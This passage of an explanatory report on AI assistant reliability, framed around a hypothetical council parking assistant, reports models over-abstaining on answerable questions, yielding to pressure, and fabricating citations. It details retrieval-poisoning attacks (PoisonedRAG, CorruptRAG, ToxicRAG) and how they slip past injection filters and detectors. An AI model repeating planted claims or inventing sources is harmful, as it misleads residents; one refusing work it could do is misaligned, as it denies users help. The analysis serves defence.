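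The probabilities suggest that both happen. For Llama-3-8B, the search raised the logarithm of the wrong answer's probability by about 1.7 on average, a factor of about 5 in the probability itself, and the wrong answer was often fairly likely already. For GPT-4o-Mini, the average rise was about 8.2, a factor of more than 3,000. Its original answers were rarely close calls, so fragility is the better explanation, at least where the rewording kept the meaning.

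Fragility also explains the HAUNT results better, because in another conversation the models had correctly labelled as false most of the false scenes they accepted. In the Arizona study, four of the seven models corrected all the mistaken replies that researchers showed them in a new chat. Checking an answer in a new chat may therefore be a useful safeguard, though it probably won't help when the model lacks the relevant fact.

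### What an optimised attack says about ordinary users

SECA can try up to 270 rewordings of one question (three rewordings of three candidates over 30 rounds), whereas a resident asks about a permit once. Suppose that one natural rewording in 200 makes the assistant give a wrong price. A search through 270 random rewordings would find at least one of these with probability

1 − (199/200)²⁷⁰ ≈ 74%

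The attack success rate would be 74%, but a resident would get the wrong price only 0.5% of the time. SECA builds on its best rewording so far, so it could find even rarer failures. These numbers are invented, but they show why you can't infer an ordinary error rate from an attack success rate. Even a 0.5% error rate could matter, because an assistant that answers 10,000 price questions a month would give 50 wrong prices without anyone attacking it.

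Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how faithful a model is under rewording, but a better search might find even worse wordings. Neither their study nor SECA measures how often real users produce wordings that cause failures. The successful SECA prompts tended to be longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals, so a resident may be less likely to trigger a failure with a short question than with an elaborate one.

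A deliberate attacker needs only one failure, even if failures are rare. The anti-council campaigner who wanted an embarrassing screenshot could search through rewordings of a question until the assistant gave a wrong price, then publish the exchange. The question would look innocent, unlike one that ended in gibberish, and readers wouldn't know how many wordings he had tried.

The film conversations are closer to ordinary use, because people often misremember films and insist that they are right. But one of the study's researchers notes in Stuff (2026) that films and novels are self-contained, and that researchers don't know how models respond to pressure in more complex settings. Most researchers also send their questions through programming interfaces, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) says that they almost never test the apps people use. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative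 AI chatbots lie* warns that the two may behave differently. Tests of longer conversations often rely on simulated users. *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) used nine invented personas in a pilot of only 27 conversations to study how unsupported premises build up over 12 turns.

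## What happens when the retrieved evidence is thin or beside the point?

A clear question with no false premise can still get an unsupported answer if the search returns the wrong text. When a resident asks "Can I use my permit on a hire car while mine is being repaired?", the council's search returns its four closest passages, which look relevant but don't cover temporary changes.

Retrieval can fail in several places between the document collection and the answer. The examples here are invented.

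| What goes wrong | Council example | A sound reply |
|---|---|---|
| No document has the answer | Nothing covers hire cars. | The documents don't cover this. |
| The search misses the right document | A page on "courtesy vehicles" has the answer but ranks ninth. | These passages don't cover this, or the assistant searches again. |
| A passage nearly matches | The resident asks for this year's price of a skip licence, and the passage gives the 2019 price. | The 2019 price, with a warning that this year's is missing. |
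| Documents conflict | The policy gives £60 for a permit and an old leaflet gives £55. | Both prices, and which is current if the dates show it. |

The assistant can't easily distinguish a gap in the documents from a failed search, because either way it receives four passages without the answer.

### Could the text support an answer?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether retrieved text is enough to answer a question. The text is sufficient if and only if the question has some answer that is plausible given the information in the text. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text fails the test. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

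The definition doesn't require *A*′ to be true, so a parking policy that misprints the £60 fee as £16 still counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a system in use doesn't have the correct answers and has to judge sufficiency from the question and the text alone. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

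They then used Gemini to label three standard sets of questions. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of questions had insufficient context, even though the dataset supplies the passages. When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, but they tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Wrong answers also usually outnumbered abstentions when the context was sufficient, so better retrieval alone wouldn't solve the problem.

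Many of the correct answers probably came from training. Others were lucky guesses, since a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question, such as the one about the hire car, is right about half the time.

### Does retrieval make models abstain less?

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that any context makes a model more confident. But the text contained the answers to many of these questions, and a good model should abstain less when it has the answer.

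A clearer test uses questions the model cannot answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds one from the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*. Its search covers only the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The test has 300 questions written from pages created after that date and 700 that can be answered from the older pages. One of the 300 is about how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour.

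They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations.

| Retrieval | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval doesn't always make models abstain less, since a single search raised abstention significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B gave copper armour 8 points (the real figure is 4), and with retrieval it abstained. A list of four other materials may help a model notice that copper is missing. But after one search, the models still failed to abstain properly on more than 40% of the unanswerable questions.

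Letting the model search again made abstention worse in 30 configurations and hardly improved accuracy. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B at first correctly abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Abstention also fell when the search returned ten passages instead of five. It fell in all 12 models tested when the system rewrote the query and reordered the results by relevance.

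Thakur and colleagues can't separate the effects of extra searches and extra text. One explanation for all these results is that when no document has the answer, a more thorough search finds more convincing near-misses. A developer who tested a new search only on answerable questions would see a tiny gain in accuracy and miss the ten-point fall in abstention.

### Missing from the documents, or missing from the world?

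Some models instead denied that the copper armour existed. Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and therefore gave 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model's sources were too old to show that the item didn't exist.

This complicates the advice to correct false premises. The assistant should tell the resident that pensioners still pay for permits, because the council's documents establish that everyone pays. But suppose the council introduces a permit for electric cars and nobody updates the documents for a week. If a resident asked about it that week, telling them that no such permit exists would be as unsupported as inventing a price. The assistant should say only that it can't find one in its documents.

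Without retrieval, extended reasoning lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, and abstentions most often turned into premise denials. That finding changes if denials count as abstentions, but the benefit of a single search remains. The prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, and saying so might have prevented some denials. The test covers only one game's wiki, so the exact rates may not carry over to council policies.

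### When the search misses the right document

The search's five results included the right passage for 91% of the answerable *Minecraft* questions. For the other 9%, the answer was in the collection, but the model might not have received it.

When the retrieved evidence is thin or irrelevant, it justifies abstaining, but abstaining can be unhelpful. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for research groups, reports that three models did worse with five retrieved abstracts than with no documents. When the search missed the relevant paper, the two Qwen models treated its absence as a reason not to answer. Qwen3.6 abstained on 75% of questions with the abstracts and 23% without them. For Qwen3.8, the figures were 50% and 4%.

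Abstaining is the better way for a council's assistant to fail, because general knowledge of British parking rules is poor evidence about one council's policy. A research assistant loses more by abstaining, since its model may have learned the answer in training. *MuninAI* recommends replacing the single search with repeated searching and checking. That should help when the right document exists, but repeated searching also lowered abstention in *DeclineCraft* when the answer didn't exist. A developer has to choose a search policy without knowing which case a particular question falls into.

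### The right fact about the wrong year

A 2019 passage on skip licences shares nearly all its words with one from this year, so their embeddings are likely to be close. A similarity search may therefore rank the old passage highly, and the model has to take its date into account.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of mistake. It used a language model to edit passages from ten question sets so that they stayed on topic but no longer contained the answer. One question asks whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or used transit in 2009, but its passage gives both shares only for 2015. Human annotators agreed with the "unanswerable" label more than 98% of the time.

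The prompt told models to reply "unknown" if the context didn't contain the answer. All 18 models still scored lower on the edited passages than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium dropped the most, from 75.8%, close to the best model's 80.1%, to 7.4%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best model still reached only 71.8%. These models date from September 2024 or earlier.

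Newer scores come from Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, which the industry analyst AIMultiple runs and last updated in August 2026. It presents 204 claims about figures that a company's earnings call never mentioned, such as DocuSign's carbon emissions for a particular quarter, so the only correct reply is "not mentioned". The call's transcript appears within a very long text, among documents that often report the same kind of figure for other companies.

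| Model | Length of text, in tokens | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, with search tools | 850,000 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 96.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 150,000 | 94.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 250,000 | 33.3% |

The best models now seem to handle this task well, but the ranking is not a fair comparison because the models weren't tested under the same conditions. Fable 5 searched a file instead of reading the whole text, and MiniMax M2.7 had much less text to read than GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 came first on BullshitBench v2 but near the bottom here, so a model that is good at rejecting nonsense may still fail to notice that a figure is missing.

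The scoring has two weaknesses. First, a model that replies "no" to the DocuSign claim gets no credit, because Dilmegani takes this to mean that the model found a different figure, but some models' "no" may have meant only that the transcript doesn't support the claim. Second, as with MultiHoax, the correct reply is always the same, so a model that gave it every time would score 100%.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to avoid that second weakness. Each question comes with two contexts that differ only in the key information, and the model should answer from one and abstain on the other. A model that always abstains would be wrong on one context in every pair.

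### Documents that disagree

Documents can conflict because one is wrong or because they answer different questions. If a leaflet gives last year's permit price of £55 and the current policy gives £60, the assistant should prefer the policy. If a page on residents' permits and a page on visitors' permits give different prices, both are right, and the assistant should report both.

Ming and colleagues tested whether models notice conflicting evidence. They joined two versions of a passage that supported different answers and told the models to reply "conflict" if they found one. On average, GPT-4 models detected the conflict 89.35% of the time and Phi-3 models 5.8%. The same instruction lowered accuracy on ordinary passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

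Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, combined both kinds of conflict. They took 500 ambiguous questions from an existing dataset, AmbigDocs, and gave each one a new mix of documents. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born, and the answer differs for the basketball player and the professor. On average, each question had 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, 1.7 of them false or irrelevant. A reply counted as correct only if it gave every valid answer and none of the false ones.

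With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 25%. Wang and colleagues then gave each document to a separate copy of the model, had the copies debate for up to three rounds, and combined their answers. This raised the scores only to 34.4% and 28%. Some replies failed only because they omitted a valid answer. But in a related analysis of the debate method with Llama, about 31% of the answers it gave were wrong, so omissions explain only some of the failures.

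The models also tended to give the answer that more documents supported. When one valid answer had a single supporting document and the other had up to three, accuracy with a single prompt fell by as much as 8%, because the models often left out the answer with less support. Adding up to three false documents to questions with two valid answers cut accuracy by 46%. Three copies of an old leaflet could therefore outweigh the council's one current policy, even though the copies add no evidence.

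Sometimes the documents conflict with what the model learned in training. In *FaithEval*, Ming and colleagues gave models passages supporting false claims about elementary science, such as that wood is magnetic, and counted the false answer as correct because it was faithful to the text. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage, but gave the answer in the false passage only 47.5% of the time. A council's assistant should follow its documents on the price of a permit, because the model has no better source, but few users would want it to accept that wood is magnetic. *Thomson* (2026) applies *FaithEval* to models for uses including legal work. It includes the unanswerable and conflicting passages but leaves out these false ones.

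Telling a model to abstain when evidence is poor is unlikely to protect it from a single false passage that looks normal. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. Such a passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so the model has no reason to abstain based on the passage alone. It would need another source or its own memory to notice the error.

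### Choosing which questions to answer

A developer could make the assistant abstain whenever a rater finds the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues consider this heavy-handed, because it would discard all the correct answers that models give from insufficient context. Their alternative combines two signals:

1. **Confidence.** For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many queries would be expensive, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each.
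2. **Sufficiency.** A small model labelled the context as sufficient or insufficient. It read the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens, and one sufficient piece was enough.

They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the signals into an estimated probability of hallucination:

*P*(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × sufficiency))

The researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* on examples where they know whether the answer was right. The system withholds an answer when the estimate is above a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and usually raises accuracy on the questions the system still answers.

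Adding the sufficiency label improved accuracy by up to 2–10% over using confidence alone at the same coverage. On HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based question set, the gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage and over 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest thresholds. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where it answered only 18.4% of questions correctly and the fitted value of *c* was zero.

Suppose residents ask 1,000 questions and the assistant answers 700. If the sufficiency label raises the accuracy of those answers from 80% to 85%, wrong answers fall from 140 to 105. The other 300 questions go unanswered in either case, although the assistant would have answered some of them correctly.

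This method is designed to produce correct answers rather than supported ones, so a lucky guess counts as a success. A council might reasonably prefer the heavy-handed rule, at least for fees and penalties, and send the remaining questions to its staff.

Training models to abstain involves a similar trade-off. In *DeclineCraft*, a small model called Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues found that none of the three models trained this way clearly improved on the trade-off ordinary models already offered.

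### Data voids

A web search can be about a subject with few reliable pages, known as a data void. The search engine may still return whatever comes closest. This is probably why Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's piece on "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. Hardly anyone would have written a serious page on whether bees power computers, so there was little else to retrieve.

Obscure queries run into data voids because few people have written about the subject. A made-up proverb is an extreme case, since no dictionary has an entry saying it isn't real. If somebody asks what it means, a search may return real proverbs with similar words, and the model can assemble a meaning from them. GPT-OSS 120B did something similar when it used information about Magma Cubes to answer a question about Sulfur Cubes.

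A leading query can fail to find reliable sources even on a familiar subject, because its wording affects which pages the search returns. Suppose a rumour spreads that the council fines people for washing cars in the street, and a resident searches for "appeal council car-washing fine". The council has no page on a fine it has never imposed, so the closest matches are posts by people who believe the rumour. The assistant receives four passages that support the rumour and none that contradict it.

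Some voids fill as interest grows. If enough people repeat the rumour, the council or a local newspaper may publish a correction that the search can find. Until then, the few existing pages have little competition, which also makes a void attractive to anyone who wants to plant a page.

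## How do attackers plant the evidence that a model relies on?

An attacker can mislead residents who use a council's AI assistant by getting a page into the collection that the assistant searches, like the planted page that sends residents to a private website to renew their permits for £25. This doesn't require access to the assistant itself. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of attack, known as poisoning, on RAG systems they built themselves, using public sets of trivia and search questions.

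### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search must return it for the attacker's target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the answer the attacker wants after reading it (the generation condition).

Suppose the attacker has *M* target questions, *Q*₁ to *Q*ₘ, and has chosen a wrong answer *R*ᵢ for each. The attacker adds a set of planted texts, Γ, to the existing collection *D*, and wants to maximise

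(1/*M*) × Σᵢ 𝟙[LLM(*Q*ᵢ, *E*(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R*ᵢ]

Here *E* is the set of passages the search returns from the enlarged collection, and 𝟙 is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The result is the attack success rate. The retrieval condition concerns which passages get into *E*, and the generation condition concerns how the model uses them.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank very high in the search but contains no answer, while a persuasive false passage may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. In the simpler version of the attack, the retrieval part is just the target question. A language model writes the other part, a false passage of about 30 words, and the attacker checks that a model reading only this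 passage gives the wrong answer. If it doesn't, the language model writes another passage. GPT-4 needed fewer than three attempts on average.

Their comparison with cruder attacks shows why both parts matter. The figures are for Google's PaLM 2 with five planted texts per question. The questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia.

| What the attacker plants | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
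|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Gibberish optimised to produce the answer (GCG) | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The retrieval part isn't always necessary. On HotpotQA, the false passages alone filled 99% of the places and the attack succeeded every time, presumably because a passage written to answer a detailed question already shares much of the question's wording.

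### Five passages among millions

Five planted texts can dominate the results of a search over millions, because the search scores each passage separately against the question and keeps only the top five. The collection behind Natural Questions held about 2.7 million texts, and the largest of the three that Zou and colleagues used held 8.8 million, but the millions of passages about other subjects score too low to compete. A planted text has to outrank the fifth-best genuine passage to get in, and if all five outrank the best genuine passage, they take every place. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five passages the model read were planted.

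With PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, a set based on Bing searches. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99% when the attacker had no access to the search software. These rates may be slightly too high, because an automatic check counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer. When people checked the replies on Natural Questions, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%.

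The results depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker can add five texts to the collection for every target question.
- The attacker knows the question in advance, and the question has a short factual answer.
- The system reads five passages, the same number as the attacker plants.
- The models are PaLM 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, all from 2023 or earlier.

The attack can still work when the system retrieves many more passages than the attacker plants. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated it on a system that retrieved 50 passages and answered with GPT-3.5-turbo. Five planted texts made up at most a tenth of what the model read, but they still succeeded on 67% of Natural Questions and 87% of HotpotQA questions. A planted text ranked first for every question on Natural Questions, and many of the 45 or so genuine passages probably didn't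 contain the answer. With only one planted text, retrieving 50 passages defeated the attack every time.

### Attacks that need one document

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that planting five texts per question is costly and likely to attract attention. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the five passages that an unattacked system retrieved for each of 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, so a single false text often competes with at most two true ones.

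The CorruptRAG attack plants one text that repeats the question, dismisses the correct answer as outdated and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information. In a second version, a language model rewrites this text to sound more natural. The attacker must know the correct answer to dismiss it, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. Both versions contain false statements but no commands to the model.

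CorruptRAG exploits the sensible rule that a newer document should override an older one. Anyone can claim that their page is newer, so the rule is safer if the date comes from a record that the page's author can't edit, such as a council's log of when it approved each policy.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) develops the same idea. Its planted document acknowledges what people used to believe, describes invented events that overturned that belief, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. The paper compares this attack with PoisonedRAG, both versions of CorruptRAG, and AuthChain, an earlier attack that supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. Each attack could plant only one document per question.

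The table shows their results beside those of Zhang and colleagues, who also tested PoisonedRAG with a single text. The ranges cover the same three question sets.

| Attack, with one document | Four GPT models, from Zhang and colleagues | Four small open models, from Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–83% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG, basic version | 84–98% | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 85–97% | 55–77% |
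| AuthChain | n/a | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | n/a | 61–91% |

The basic version of CorruptRAG worked far better in its inventors' test than in the later one. The two tests used different models, search software and document collections, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the gap. The small models were much less resistant to the rewritten version and to ToxicRAG, which give the model more of a reason to change its answer, than to the basic version, so these results don't show that small models resist poisoning better.

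It is uncertain whether ToxicRAG is more effective than rival attacks. Its success rate was 0 to 11 percentage points higher than the best rival's, but these results come from single runs in which the attacks may have faced different questions. Lu and colleagues also report a second set of runs with Llama-3-8B, apparently with the same settings. ToxicRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was 71% in one set and 88% in the other, and this 17-point difference is larger than any of its leads over the best rival.

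The collections were also tiny. For Natural Questions, the system searched 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted documents, one for each target question. Almost half the collection was planted, and so was almost half of what the search returned, although only one planted document concerned the question being asked. The MS MARCO test was more realistic because its collection held 9,139 genuine passages. There, the search returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, and ToxicRAG succeeded on 61–63%. So the harder part was getting a planted document retrieved, because once the search returned one, the model nearly always gave the attacker's answer.

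None of these results covers the leading models of 2026. The newest model that Lu and colleagues attacked was the small Qwen3-4B, and the GPT models in the other test are even older. Among those GPT models, the newer ones were not much more resistant. CorruptRAG succeeded 84–89% of the time against GPT-4o and 86–94% against GPT-3.5-turbo. A model can resist when it already has good reason to reject the claim, as GPT-4o often did with Ming and colleagues' false passages about elementary science. But a model is unlikely to have learned in training how one council handles permit renewals, so it would have little reason to doubt the planted parking page.

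### Does the attacker need the exact question?

A planted page that worked for only one exact wording would mislead few people, because residents phrase the same request differently. Some type "How do I renew my permit?", some ask where to get a new permit, and others write that theirs runs out on Friday.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the attack still works when each question is reworded before the search. On Natural Questions, the success rate of basic CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 91%. On MS MARCO it fell further, but both versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded at least 74% of the time. An embedding search can find relevant text even when the wording differs, which helps the attacker as much as the resident. The attacker has to guess what people will ask a council about, which is easy, but doesn't have to guess how they will phrase it.

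Attackers have more difficulty changing a system's answers to related questions. For example, if the basic version of the attack plants a false answer to "What century do we live in?", the system still correctly answers "no" when asked whether we are living in the 19th century. Zhang and colleagues designed the rewritten version partly to overcome this, by turning the false answer into a more general false claim.

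### From test collections to the open web

When an assistant searches the web, an attacker can easily add a text to what it searches, because anyone can publish a page. Zou and colleagues suggest that attackers could edit Wikipedia, post fake news or set up their own websites, and that an insider could add texts to a company's private collection. They cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

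The retrieval condition is harder to meet because web search engines usually consider signs of a site's reputation, such as which other sites link to it, as well as how closely a page resembles the question. Repeating the question at the top of a new page about renewing a British passport won't be enough to displace the government's own page. In a data void, a planted page faces much less competition.

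Wang and colleagues found a preference for answers supported by more documents, so repeating a claim across several pages may be more effective than publishing it on one. An attacker with ten websites could publish the parking claim on all of them, and a model that counted pages would treat the claim as widely supported. Checking who runs the sites, or whether the texts share a source, would make the model harder to fool.

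We can't infer from the experiments' success rates how often this happens on the web. Lu and colleagues kept their documents out of public search engines, so their results come entirely from research systems. The rates also cover only questions the attacker chose. Suppose a planted page targets a question that makes up one in 10,000 of those an assistant receives. An attack that succeeds 97% of the time would then corrupt about one answer in 10,000, and an audit of ordinary questions would probably miss it. The fraudster behind the parking page could still make money at that rate, because each resident who is taken in pays £25.

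### Why filters for hidden commands miss false statements

Many systems already screen retrieved text for prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a screen would also catch CorruptRAG. On the Natural Questions dataset, their detector, a language model, caught 95% of prompt injections with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught only 10% of CorruptRAG attacks with a false-alarm rate of 20%, so it was twice as likely to flag clean text as planted text.

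Another defence, designed to stop the model from following instructions in retrieved text, cut the success rate of prompt injection from 78% to 63%, but basic CorruptRAG still succeeded 94% of the time. Like basic CorruptRAG, the planted parking page contains no instruction, so it would probably get past both defences.

Supplying more correct information cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. That makes sense if CorruptRAG works by discrediting the correct answer. Extra passages that repeat "£60" do little to help once the model treats £60 as the old price.

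### Three detection methods from 2026

Newer methods look for signs of poisoning itself. The first, TRIS, is a set of three filters between the search and the model:

1. **Clustering.** A second embedding model, different from the one used in the search, sorts the retrieved passages into three groups by similarity. The filter keeps the largest group.
2. **Overlap.** The filter discards any passage whose opening words largely repeat the question.
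3. **Consistency.** A language model answers the question without any documents. It then checks each passage against that answer and discards those that strongly contradict it, unless there is evidence of a genuine update. If it is unsure, it keeps the passage.

With the first two filters as the default, Bin Munir and colleagues cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Most of the benefit came from the overlap filter, which by itself cut the rate on Natural Questions to 4%. But an attacker can evade this filter by paraphrasing the question. When they tried this, the search still returned an average of 4.97 of the five planted texts, and the overlap filter removed almost none of them. The attack then succeeded 32% of the time with the first two filters and 15% with all three. The consistency filter added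 16 to 19 seconds per question.

The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for this test, but its averages for Natural Questions are enough to estimate one. The first two filters removed about 17 of the 50 passages, of which only about 2.5 were planted, so they missed half of the planted texts and discarded about a third of the genuine passages. That loss is tolerable when 50 passages contain a lot of repetition, but it would be a serious problem for an assistant that retrieves four.

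The second method, TRACE, looks for words with an unusual influence on the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure the influence of each token in a passage as

influence(*x*ᵢ) = ‖∇ log *P*(*y* | *x*)‖

where *x*ᵢ is the token's embedding, *y* is a stock phrase such as "Yes, the answer is:", and the gradient ∇ shows how sensitive the probability of that phrase is to *x*ᵢ. TRACE picks the most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same ones recur across several passages, it repeats the test with those words in place of the stock phrase. It raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

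A balanced setting caught 88% of five-text PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of attacks, which would help an investigator. But honest sources also repeat each other, and the false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. That figure comes from only 17 sets of passages, tested on three models.

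Even a false-alarm rate of 13% would be too high for automatic blocking. Suppose the council's assistant receives 10,000 questions and the search returns planted texts for ten of them. TRACE would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 1,300 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screen, followed by a further check on whatever it flags.

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combine several signals into a score called the Trust Index:

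*T* = 0.4*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*)

*F* measures how well the retrieved documents support the answer, *C* measures how consistent the documents are with each other, and *P* is the estimated probability of poisoning, based on features such as suspicious phrases and internal contradictions. When *P* is above 0.7, a further penalty lowers the score. The system classifies an answer as untrustworthy if the final score is below 0.5.

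In each run of 100 tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 15 documents were altered. Detection depended heavily on the kind of alteration.

| What the attacker does to the document | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Appends an instruction | 100% |
| Appends a contradictory statement | 53% |
| Adds subtle false qualifications | 20% |
| Replaces a name or number | 0% |
| A mixture of all four | 40% |

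These percentages are rough because each run had only 15 altered documents, but the order is clear. Changing the £60 fee to £16 leaves no odd phrasing for the detector to find. In the mixed test, the system raised no false alarms when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. With Qwen 3.5 35B, it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean cases, because Qwen's cautious phrasing made its answers look less well supported. Giri and colleagues could reduce these errors by setting a different threshold for each model. On FEVER, a set of factual claims, the system was right 73% of the time, while trusting every document would have been right 85% of the time.

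### Would they stop the parking page?

The planted parking page is a single, fluent document that makes a plausible claim. Nobody has tested the three methods on exactly this case, but their designs give a good idea of how they would handle it.

TRIS would probably fail with only four passages to sort. When Bin Munir and colleagues cut the number of retrieved passages to five, clustering became unreliable and attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time despite the filters. The overlap filter might catch the page if it opened with "How do I renew my permit?", but it would also discard the council's own list of frequently asked questions, where every entry opens that way. The consistency filter works only if the model already has an answer to the question. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained every time and kept every document. It would presumably do the same for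 a council's renewal procedure. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, which make a false claim look like an update, might also get through the filter's exception for genuine updates, but Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS only on forms of PoisonedRAG.

TRACE needs the same influential words to recur in several documents, so one planted page would not normally trigger it. Chen and colleagues say they have not validated TRACE against single-document attacks, but argue that attackers who plant fewer texts succeed less often. This holds for PoisonedRAG, but much less for attacks such as CorruptRAG, which were designed to work with one document.

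The Trust Index has a different problem. If the assistant repeats the planted page accurately, the page supports the answer, which raises *F*. Suppose *F* is 0.9. Giri and colleagues found that *P* averaged about 0.32 when they had only replaced names or numbers, so take the same value here. Even if the documents are completely inconsistent and *C* is zero, the score is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.53

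which is just above the threshold, so the system would trust the answer. The value of *F* is invented, but the example shows that checking an answer against its sources can't reveal that a source is false.

Comparing sources is more promising. RobustRAG, an older defence that Bin Munir and colleagues also tested, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted page can influence only one of the separate answers. At its best setting, it held PoisonedRAG's success rate to 7% on Natural Questions and 3% on HotpotQA, in a small test of 30 questions from each dataset. This works when several genuine passages give the right answer. If the council has only one page on renewals, that page and the planted one would get equal weight.

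The council's most effective defence is to control what gets into the index. Leaving out the public consultation area would block the planted page without anyone having to judge its wording, and the assistant could still answer questions about fees and renewals. Staff could also mark the current policy as authoritative, so that it overrides any page that contradicts it.

An assistant that searches the whole web would be much less useful if it were limited to such a short list of approved sources. It can still restrict sources for particular kinds of question, for example by accepting payment instructions only from the organisation that is owed the money. That rule would block the parking page however well it was written, as long as the assistant can tell which website belongs to the council.

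## Why do requests for sources produce false or irrelevant ones?

Asking an AI model for sources can help readers check its claims. But when the model gives a reference, it also claims that the cited work exists and that the work supports the sentence, and either claim may be wrong.

The council's assistant had this problem when a resident asked which by-law sets the £35 penalty for an expired permit. Suppose the answer is section 4 of By-law 22, which isn't among the 40 documents the assistant searches. Its reply could fail in four ways.

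| Failure | Reply | What the resident finds |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | "A council by-law sets the penalty." | Nothing to look up |
| Fabricated citation | "By-law 31, section 2" | The council has only 25 by-laws. |
| Real citation, wrong details | "By-law 22, section 7" | The right by-law, but section 7 covers refunds. |
| Non-supporting citation | "By-law 14, section 3(b)" | A real by-law about dogs in parks |

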